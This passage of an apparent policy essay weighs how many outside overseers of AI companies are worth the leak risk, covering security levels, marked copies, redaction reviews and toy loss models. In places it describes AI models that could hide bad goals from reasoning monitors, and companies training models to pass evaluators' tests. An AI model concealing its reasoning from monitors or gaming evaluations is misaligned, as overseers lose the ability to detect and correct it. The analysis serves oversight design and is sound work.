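An overseer who reads a document on the company's premises and leaves without a copy adds a personal leak rate but does not increase m. In a supervised session, someone from the company also stays in the room, which makes it harder to photograph the pages.

The closest thing to a test of supervised reading comes from British retail sales figures. After officials lost early access to the figures, journalists continued to see them early in a locked room, and the suspicious price movements still stopped. But the journalists had to keep the figures secret for only 40 minutes, whereas an evaluator goes home every evening knowing the sensitive information.

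Overseers who work on site lose their own tools, the help of colleagues elsewhere and the chance to recheck a document after the visit. They can still see a lot. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with a team that amounted to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which includes measurements from training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

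For models, the parties can choose where to run the tests. In remote testing, the evaluator sends questions over the internet and stores the answers on its own servers, while the weights stay at the company. That is how outputs from sensitive models could end up in the METR database that was open to outsiders in May. METR counted that incident and the earlier key theft as near-misses, and spent more on security afterwards. If the evaluator instead runs its tests on the company's computers, the answers stay there too, but the company can read the questions and train its next model to pass the tests.

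Sealed hardware could hide each side's material from the other. Some processors can encrypt a program's data while it runs, so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and can produce a signed record of which program ran. The company would load its model, the evaluator would load its tests, and only the agreed scores would come out. Nobody seems to have recorded how often this arrangement leaks, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list breaking into secure hardware among their 44 routes of attack. The evaluator would also learn less, because someone who sees only a low score can't read the model's answers to find out whether the model is safe or the test was faulty.

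Even scores can carry information out. Ten thousand pass-or-fail results can hold 1,250 bytes, or roughly 200 words of text. That is far too little for a weights file of several terabytes, but it might be enough to describe a training method, so the company would still have to check what the evaluator's tests can read.

If an overseer must take a copy away, the company can make it expire. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend copies that become unreadable after a set time or when they lose contact with the company's network. This shortens t, the time the copy is exposed. If an evaluator's systems leak at the invented rate of 0.02 a year, storing a document for three months carries a 0.5% risk, and storing it for five years carries a 9.5% risk. But once the copy expires, the overseer can no longer prove what the document contained, which matters if the company disputes the overseer's findings.

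### RAND's five levels

Compartmentalisation reduces how many people know the whole secret and how much harm any one person can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built it into five security levels for algorithmic insights, one for each grade of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. They wrote the levels for a company's own staff, so the last column, on overseers, is an inference.

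| Level | Attackers it should stop | How the company divides information | What an overseer would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No division; any employee can open anything | An ordinary account opens everything |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Teams share only with those who need to know, by custom | A team leader decides what to show |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal insiders | Named compartments with access lists, codewords and separate secrecy agreements | An agreement for each compartment, and a log of every transfer |
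| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers | A separate encryption key for each compartment; two people to open the most sensitive material | No personal devices, and a search on the way out |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one | A security clearance, and no access to the whole |

An imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, chooses training data and needs to know how the savings from a secret training recipe depend on that data. At level 1, Chen can open the recipe. At level 2, Chen's manager asks the team that owns the recipe, and the team leader sends a summary of how the savings vary. At level 3, a researcher cleared for the recipe writes the summary, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed between these two compartments before. At levels 2 and 3, a hacker who takes over Chen's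 account gets the summary but can't reach the recipe.

Overseers have to ask questions across many compartments. At level 3, the monitoring system flags this as a sign of spying, so the company would need to exempt overseers or investigate them constantly. At level 5, only people cleared under one country's system can see the most sensitive insights, which are not routinely shared with foreign governments. An American company that followed this rule could not show such an insight to the European AI Office.

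The evidence for the levels is expert opinion. The experts RAND consulted agreed strongly that compartmentalisation is the foundation of protecting insights, but nobody has counted leaks at companies with and without it. They disagreed about measures that slow research. Those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it is expensive, and those who stressed the expense mostly accepted that it works, so they disagreed about whether protecting a particular insight is worth the expense. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals, which those from intelligence considered essential.

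Companies can reach the first two levels quickly, and many may already have. Levels 4 and 5 require special buildings and possibly government help, which can take years. Compartments also reduce the number of colleagues who can talk carelessly about a secret, by Quist's method of counting pairs.

### When no overseer sees the whole

The main objection to compartmentalisation is that an overseer who sees only one part may miss a danger that shows up when somebody puts the parts together. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 models were unlikely to sabotage anything important. The reviewers asked how far training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which testers read for signs of bad intent. If training has discouraged reasoning that looks bad, a model could pursue a bad goal without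 writing it down. A tester with only the transcripts would see nothing wrong, and a trainer who never saw the transcripts wouldn't know that anyone was relying on them.

A similar problem came up with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that it resembled its predecessor closely enough for the predecessor's good behaviour to be reassuring. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) says that private information about changes in scale and training, together with METR's own tests, made the reviewers doubt this. They could not have reached that view from the tests alone.

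A single cleared person could hold the whole secret and look for such connections. This keeps n at one, but it gives up most of the protection that division provides. Suppose a method has three parts, each useless without the others, and three people know one part each. At a leak rate of 0.001 a year, the chance that all three leak in the same year is one in a billion. If a fourth person knows all three parts, the chance that the method leaks is about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from that person. Real methods rarely divide so neatly, so the difference would be smaller. Giving one person the whole secret also conflicts with RAND's higher levels, which are meant to ensure that no insider can obtain a complete set of insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that this goal is hard to meet in AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

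Another option is to let overseers ask questions. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen about the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that an automated check for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of tasks, and that staff had reviewed those tasks by hand. METR then downgraded its concern from significant to minor. It also learned that one of Anthropic's tests had methodological problems, and became slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. This approach works only if the overseer knows what to ask and the company answers truthfully. A single cleared person could help verify the company's answers by checking a sample against the original documents.

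### Twenty insiders and 50 overseers, with two measures

The earlier case of 20 insiders and 50 overseers left out the risk from computer systems. Suppose the overseers come from five organisations, ten from each. Each person has a leak rate of 0.001 a year, and the computer systems of each organisation that stores the method, including the company, have a rate of 0.02 a year. The company can have overseers read the method on its premises, or tell only one person from each organisation how it works and give the other 45 a summary, or do both. The table counts only leaks of the method itself.

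| Arrangement | Leaks a year the overseers add | Yearly risk | Added points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders only | none | 3.9% | none |
| All 50 learn the method, and each organisation stores it | 0.150 | 17.3% | 13.4 |
| Five learn the method, and each organisation stores it | 0.105 | 13.5% | 9.6 |
| All 50 read the method on the premises | 0.050 | 8.6% | 4.7 |
| Five read the method on the premises | 0.005 | 4.4% | 0.5 |

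Together the two measures cut the added leak rate to a thirtieth. Cutting the number of readers does little on its own, because five organisations still store the document. This result depends on the invented rate for computer systems. If that rate were 0.001, on-site reading alone would cut the overseers' added rate by only 9%, and limiting the method to five people would cut it by 82%. A company that doesn't know which rate is right has good reason to use both.

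The 45 people with the summary can still leak it. If leaking it does a tenth as much harm as leaking the method, they add an expected loss equal to 0.0045 leaks of the method a year, almost as much as the five people who know the method. With their share included, the two measures cut the expected loss to about a sixteenth of what it was.

### Choosing the people and tracing the leaker

Vetting lowers λ. METR runs background and reference checks on the people it hires, and RAND's level 3 includes similar screening. By the earlier estimates for American security clearances, vetting could make people between one-sixth and seven-eighths less likely to spy. If other kinds of leak fall as much as spying, vetting would cut the combined rate for 50 overseers from 0.05 a year to between 0.042 and 0.006. Vetting also takes time, and a six-month check is useless for a secret that lasts four months.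 Strict rules on nationality would exclude some of the few people able to do the work.

A ban on working for two rival companies at once lowers the chance that a secret reaches a rival, the recipient who could use it best. The companies and evaluators have been discussing such bans. If a ban applied only to individuals, an evaluator could assign separate teams to rival companies, much as METR restricts a sensitive project to the people working on it. A ban on whole organisations would prevent an evaluator from comparing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which an evaluator limited to one client could not have done.

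Cooling-off periods keep people from joining a rival for some time after their access ends. A one-year period outlasts a secret that stays sensitive for four months, but covers only the first fifth of one that stays sensitive for five years. If Brian Sweet had had to wait a year before joining KPMG, the 2015 inspection list would have been largely useless by the time he arrived. A wait would not have stopped Cynthia Holder, who sent KPMG confidential information while she still worked for the regulator. Someone also has to pay people while they wait. An evaluator who works for two years and then sits out one needs three years' income, and without it, fewer good researchers will apply.

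Legal penalties lower λ only for people who leak on purpose and fear being caught. Charles Littlejohn expected prison and leaked anyway. Penalties can also fail when the law doesn't cover what was leaked, as when prosecutors had to drop the KPMG case because inspection plans didn't count as property. Harsh penalties could also scare an overseer out of reporting a real danger, so a government that adds penalties for overseers could exempt whistleblowers. RAND's level 2, which consists mostly of basic precautions, already includes whistleblower protection.

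Marking each reader's copy makes a leak easier to trace, which should strengthen any penalty. In one method, the company puts a hidden marker in each copy. Choosing between two wordings in seven places gives 128 versions, enough for 70 people. In another, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "canary trap", the company slightly alters the content, for example one setting in a training recipe, and watches for the altered version to appear elsewhere. Both methods can reduce the suspects from 70 to one, but only if a leaked copy comes to light. If a foreign state uses a stolen recipe quietly, the owner has nothing to compare. Two readers can also find the differences by comparing their copies.

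Nobody seems to have measured how much marked copies reduce leaks. In the earlier example, everyone's leak rate doubled from 0.0005 to 0.001 a year because a larger group made leakers feel safer. If marking undid this completely, the 70 people's combined rate would fall from 0.07 to 0.035. Marking also means that some of what the overseer reads is deliberately wrong. An auditor who tries to reproduce a result with an altered setting could blame the company for an error that the company planted. The company could avoid most of this problem by altering only details that don't affect the audit and telling overseers that the copies are marked.

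### Redaction and delay

Redaction lets the public read a conclusion without learning the method behind it. But a company might also black out whatever embarrasses it, so someone outside the company needs to read both the redacted and the full versions.

METR reviewed the redactions in the 2025 Opus 4 report. The redacted passages described how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one another, and the state of its internal research. METR judged the redactions justified on balance and confirmed that the public version marked each one. It also asked Anthropic to summarise the hidden evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, because METR's own conclusion relied on it. Anthropic kept the figures secret but disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4,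 so readers knew what kind of evidence existed and who had checked it.

For the Opus 4.6 report in March 2026, METR considered what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's reasons for them were sound, whether they balanced secrecy and transparency fairly, and whether any of them mattered to a point on which METR disagreed. Anthropic had removed five passages, labelling four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It concluded that publishing all five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

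This kind of review has a gap because METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to omit from its report other information it had shared with METR privately. A company can therefore avoid redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of the report from the start. The February 2026 report that METR reviewed in May had no specific redactions, though that review also drew on non-public evidence.

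By October, Anthropic could also redact what METR wrote. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, and that it removed nothing. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment, but METR still had the right to disclose this and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Such a disclosure reveals no secrets, so a company has little reason to refuse it.

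An accurate summary can still mislead. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording would not have revealed any technique, so it would have improved oversight without adding leak risk. METR noticed the difference only because it could read both versions.

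METR is one small organisation, and the company decides whether to give it access. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and to subpoena Anthropic for what else it knows. A subpoena would make the overseer less dependent on the company's goodwill, but it would also add recipients. If 40 lawmakers and aides read the material, they would add 0.04 expected leaks a year at the rate used above, eight times as many as the five cleared overseers.

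Delaying publication lowers the harm because rivals may discover the secret on their own in the meantime. If rivals have a constant monthly chance of discovering a method and take four months on average, it has only a 5% chance of still being secret after a year. If they take five years on average, the chance is 82%, so a one-year delay does little to reduce the harm. Delay also makes the information less useful to the overseer, because a warning about a model may arrive after the company has replaced it.

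### Ideas that people can remember

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that one person can memorise a small insight. Once an overseer understands it, expiring copies, encryption, exit searches and a ban on phones no longer protect it, because they act on files and devices. On-site reading still keeps the insight off the overseer's office systems, but the overseer's own leak rate continues to apply for as long as the insight is valuable.

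Marks placed in a document's wording to trace leaks are lost when a leaker explains the idea aloud. A setting altered for the same purpose can survive, but only if the leaker remembers the number and the rival uses it without testing others. Vetting, limits on changing jobs and legal penalties still work because they apply to the person rather than the document, although a cooling-off period between jobs has to last as long as the information needs to stay secret.

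Letting recipients read material only on the premises protects larger insights better. Nobody memorises a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code, so most of it stays protected. An expert might remember the main idea but forget the settings, and a rival would then have to use computing power on experiments to find them.

Giving the overseer only a summary is the most reliable protection, because people can't leak details they never learned. But even a summary that states only the saving in the running example is easy to remember, and a rival who heard it would know that such a method exists and is worth looking for. The company could give a range instead of the exact saving, if a range is enough for the regulator to judge whether dangerous models will arrive sooner.

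## How many overseers are worth the leak risk

Even with safer access, each overseer adds some leak risk, so somebody still has to decide how many to admit. Each additional overseer mainly adds another chance that someone notices a danger the company has concealed, or an abuse of power by the people who run it. A second body also helps if the first fails because it wants the company's approval or has to keep quiet. KPMG hired officials from the body that inspected it, and secrecy rules stopped the Australian tax office from telling Treasury what it had found about PwC.

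Overseers probably add more if they differ from one another. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined every reported fraud at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators did more to expose fraud than investors, auditors and the SEC. People with access to inside information were more likely to speak up, which is a reason to give overseers that access.

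Even together, these people miss a lot of corporate fraud. After the Enron scandal broke in 2001, clients of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, came under much closer scrutiny. The extra misconduct that surfaced suggests that at most about a third of fraud normally comes to light.

### A simple model

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance that an AI company is concealing a serious problem, and that each overseeing body has a 30% chance of catching it, independently of the others. Suppose also that a leak does as much harm as missing the problem, that the company's own people and systems have a leak risk of 0.05 a year, and that each body adds 0.02.

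The first body catches a concealed problem in 3% of years and adds a leak in 2%, so it is worth having. The second helps only when the first has missed the problem, which makes its contribution 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 2.1%. That is just enough. The third contributes 1.5% and is not worth adding. In general, body number k is worth adding if

q × c × (1 − c)^(k−1) > a × h

Here q is the chance that a problem exists, c is each body's chance of catching it, a is the leak risk each body adds, and h is the harm of a leak divided by the harm of a missed problem.

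The table shows losses per 1,000 years, with a leak and a missed problem each counted as one loss. In the last column, safer access halves the risk that each body adds.

| Bodies | Missed problems | Leaks | Total | Total with safer access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 50 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 70 | 140.0 | 130.0 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 90 | 139.0 | 119.0 |
| 3 | 34.3 | 110 | 144.3 | 114.3 |
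| 4 | 24.0 | 130 | 154.0 | 114.0 |
| 5 | 16.8 | 150 | 166.8 | 116.8 |

Total losses are lowest with two bodies under ordinary access and with four under safer access, but they hardly change near the minimum. Over 1,000 years, having one body instead of two adds one loss, while halving the risk from two bodies prevents 20. A company that has one overseer with poor access arrangements would gain more from fixing those arrangements than from adding a second overseer.

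At the rates invented earlier, METR's six staff in Anthropic's offices would add only about 0.006 leaks a year. Five such oversight bodies would be worth the leak risk.

### Which input matters most

| Change to the model | Bodies worth having |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A problem is twice as likely | 4 |
| A problem is half as likely | 0 |
| Each body catches 60% of problems | 2 |
| Each body catches 15% of problems | 0 |
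| Missing a problem is ten times as bad as a leak | 8 |
| A leak is twice as bad as missing a problem | 0 |
| The company's own leak rate is 1 a year | 5 |

Having better overseers doesn't justify adding more of them here. If each catches 60% of problems, the first catches most of them and leaves few for the third to find.

How bad a leak is compared with missing the problem matters most, because reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of a hundred. If a leak is more than one and a half times as bad, even the first body is not worth its risk. The chance of a problem has the same mathematical effect, but it can't exceed 100%, and the company can partly control the leak risk from each body.

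The company's own leak risk makes almost no difference while it is small. It matters in the last row, where insiders will probably leak the secret anyway, as in the earlier circle of 1,000.

### Overseers who fail together

The model assumes that the bodies fail independently, which is optimistic. Suppose the company can hide half of all problems from every overseer, because they all rely on documents it chooses to show them, and each body catches 60% of the other half. Each body still catches 30% of all problems, but the second now catches a problem the first missed in only 1.2% of years, too few to justify its leak risk. With safer access, the number of bodies worth having falls from four to two.

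OpenAI's four outside assessors all work within limits that OpenAI agreed to, so all four could miss a problem in something OpenAI left out. An overseer with a different source of information, such as a regulator that can demand documents, could be worth more than a fifth assessor on similar terms.

In 2004, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make nuclear plants less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* recounts Sagan's comparison with aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another stops, but any engine can catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, any added guard might be working for the attackers, and guards may do less if they expect their colleagues to act. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a facility that keeps hiring guards without getting better at supervising them. Security improved at first, then fell before reaching its target. An AI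 company that admits more overseers without enlarging its security team could have the same problem.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's result depends on how each guard's effectiveness is assumed to fall as more are added. Sagan assumed that it starts at 75% and drops by 15 percentage points with each extra guard, which makes a force of six useless. When Bunn instead multiplied it by 0.85 for each extra guard, the force no longer became useless, but nobody knew which assumption was right.

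The overseer model is just as sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. If adding a second body makes both slightly less careful, cutting each one's chance of catching a problem from 30% to 28.5%, the second body adds 1.9 points instead of 2.1 and is no longer worth having.

Bunn also pointed out that with more guards, no guard ever has to be alone with anything critical. Similarly, two overseers from different bodies could read a secret together and watch each other. Bunn proposed finding the real curve by using results from the mock attacks that nuclear plants already stage. A regulator could test overseers in a similar way, by having a company plant a known problem and seeing which bodies find it. That would replace the invented 30% with a measurement.

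### The case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, puts the harm of a leak far above the model's figure. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he argues that the secrets behind advanced AI need at least as much protection as governments give nuclear secrets. He expected algorithmic secrets to be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power, whereas he estimated that American export controls on chips raise Chinese developers' computing costs only about threefold.

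He also argues that a leak would make AI less safe. A country with a lead of a year or two could take time to make its AI safe, but with a lead of only a month or two it would have to race. By shortening the lead, a leak would make the accidents that overseers are supposed to prevent more likely.

Aschenbrenner's best historical example is from 1940, when Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a result suggesting that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite wrongly and had no published figure to check against. The German project chose heavy water instead, a mistake that may have set it back years and that Aschenbrenner believes doomed it.

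Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies can keep their secrets. Trading firms do, even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. He estimates that only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, although thousands across the industry had access to the most important secrets when he wrote. He accepts that security slows research, but argues that a country is better off working at 90% speed than having everything stolen.

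None of this rules out overseers, and a few officials with security clearances would fit his plan. But if a company cut its circle to 30 insiders, 50 overseers would be more than half the people who knew.

### The case against building powerful AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, once thought that openness would set off a dangerous race, but he now thinks the race is happening anyway. He argues in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the greater danger is a company secretly building AI that matches the best human experts at every mental task.

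Kokotajlo expects such a company to keep its system hidden for months. A few dozen people would judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one is a leak risk. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that it would ignite the atmosphere, and their colleagues calculated that it would not. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments about AI, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

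He thinks the most likely result is AI that its makers wrongly believe to be safe. Even if it were safe, the few people who controlled it could use it to seize power. In the model, a 50% chance of a problem ten times as bad as a leak would justify 13 oversight bodies.

Kokotajlo would go much further than 13. He wants companies to publish what their best systems can do and their reasons for thinking them safe, and to let employees criticise those reasons in public. He also wants at least 10,000 outside researchers to be able to test the models a company uses internally, under heavy monitoring. If 10,000 people knew a training method, a leak rate of 0.001 per person per year would mean about ten leaks a year. But these researchers would only send questions to a model, so they would have no method to leak.

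### The case that the secrets are already out

Some people think AI companies' secrets escape so easily that overseers add little to the risk of leaks. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Aschenbrenner, assumes that China gets nightly downloads of all American AI research. Researchers also carry what they know to new employers. In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Each of them probably knows more that would be useful to a rival than an evaluator learns in a few weeks.

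American companies also accuse Chinese rivals of catching up through distillation, which means training on another model's answers. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* summarises a June 2026 newspaper report on those complaints. Distillation doesn't involve an overseer either. Buck doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce".

If this view is right, the table's row for a leak rate of 1 a year is the realistic one, and five bodies are worth having. But Andreessen assumes this without offering evidence, and a company that has lost some secrets may still have others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think protecting algorithmic insights is hard but "not intractable". The argument also gets weaker as security improves. Buck expects companies to become more secretive as AI speeds up their research, so overseers may add the most risk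 when the public most needs them.

### Where the positions part

Aschenbrenner and Andreessen agree that security was terrible. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing, regardless of what the companies tell the public. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner replies, in effect, that companies should fix their security.

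The evidence since then doesn't settle whether rivals have the secrets. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead by default if they could defend their secrets, but Chinese models have trailed by months. Theft would explain the narrow gap, but so would independent discovery, published research and distillation. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence services can say how much each contributed.

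They also disagree about what a leak would do. Aschenbrenner thinks it would shorten the lead that makes caution possible. Kokotajlo thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so learning of an American breakthrough would not speed them up much. That argument is less convincing for smaller American companies than for China, because the companies have no spies and a leak could give them a method they would not otherwise have.

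Part of the disagreement arises because people have different information in mind. Aschenbrenner wants to protect methods and weights. Kokotajlo would keep weights from terrorists and mostly wants the public to have findings, such as test scores and safety arguments, which he thinks would do little to help China race faster. Buck says no publicly known change in model architecture since OpenAI's GPT-1 has been important for understanding whether AI is aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend.

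If leaking findings does a tenth as much harm as leaking a method, it is worth having eight oversight bodies instead of two. People who disagree about China could still agree on that. One or two people might need the method itself in exceptional cases, such as the earlier examples of training that distorts a model's written reasoning and techniques discovered by a company's own AI.

Kokotajlo also gives a reason to expect overseers to fail together. He argues that a company's leaders would want the president on their side, and that a president who shared the secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor. Federal overseers might then be no more independent than the company's managers. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on the federal government for vetting and protection, so it could leave every overseer answerable to the same people. A court, a state regulator or a foreign regulator would be a better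 second overseer than another federal office.

### When the leak is the oversight

Sometimes a leak exposes wrongdoing that overseers are meant to catch. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the ACFE, an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 fraud cases in 143 countries. Tips exposed 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Employees therefore exposed at least a fifth of the frauds.

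Staff at AI companies have also spoken out. In 2024 Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. In September 2026 the researcher Coxon left Anthropic after three years working on training there and at OpenAI. Coxon's resignation letter drew more than 100 million views and helped bring three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Constantin reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers after it dismissed three safety researchers.

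In the model, employees who report problems can replace an outside overseer. Suppose ten employees know of a concealed problem and each has a 3.5% chance of reporting it. Together they have a 30% chance of exposing it, the same as one outside body, and they add no new recipients of the company's secrets because they already know them. With these employees in place, only one outside body is worth adding.

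Measures against leaks also discourage warnings. Suppose a lockdown halves everyone's willingness to disclose anything. The company's own leak risk falls from 0.05 to 0.025, and the staff's chance of exposing a problem falls from 30% to 16%. With no outside overseers, the company avoids 25 leaks in 1,000 years and misses 14 more problems. The lockdown is worthwhile if a leak and a missed problem are equally harmful, but it does far more harm than good if missing a problem is ten times as bad.

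Whistleblowers cannot fully replace overseers. They may misjudge a danger they have seen only part of, and nobody checks what they take with them. An employee who publishes a folder of internal documents to prove a safety problem may also reveal a training method.

A law can reduce this problem by authorising a government office to receive warnings, so that a report to it is no longer a leak. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that most American whistleblower laws protect private employees who report illegal acts, but many of AI's dangers are not illegal. California's SB 53 covers safety warnings, but only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A Senate bill from May 2025 would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national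 security.

Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026. A version proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill also covers contractors, which might include some embedded evaluators. If that version became law and covered them, evaluators whose reports a company had redacted could take the missing evidence to the government without leaking it to anyone else.
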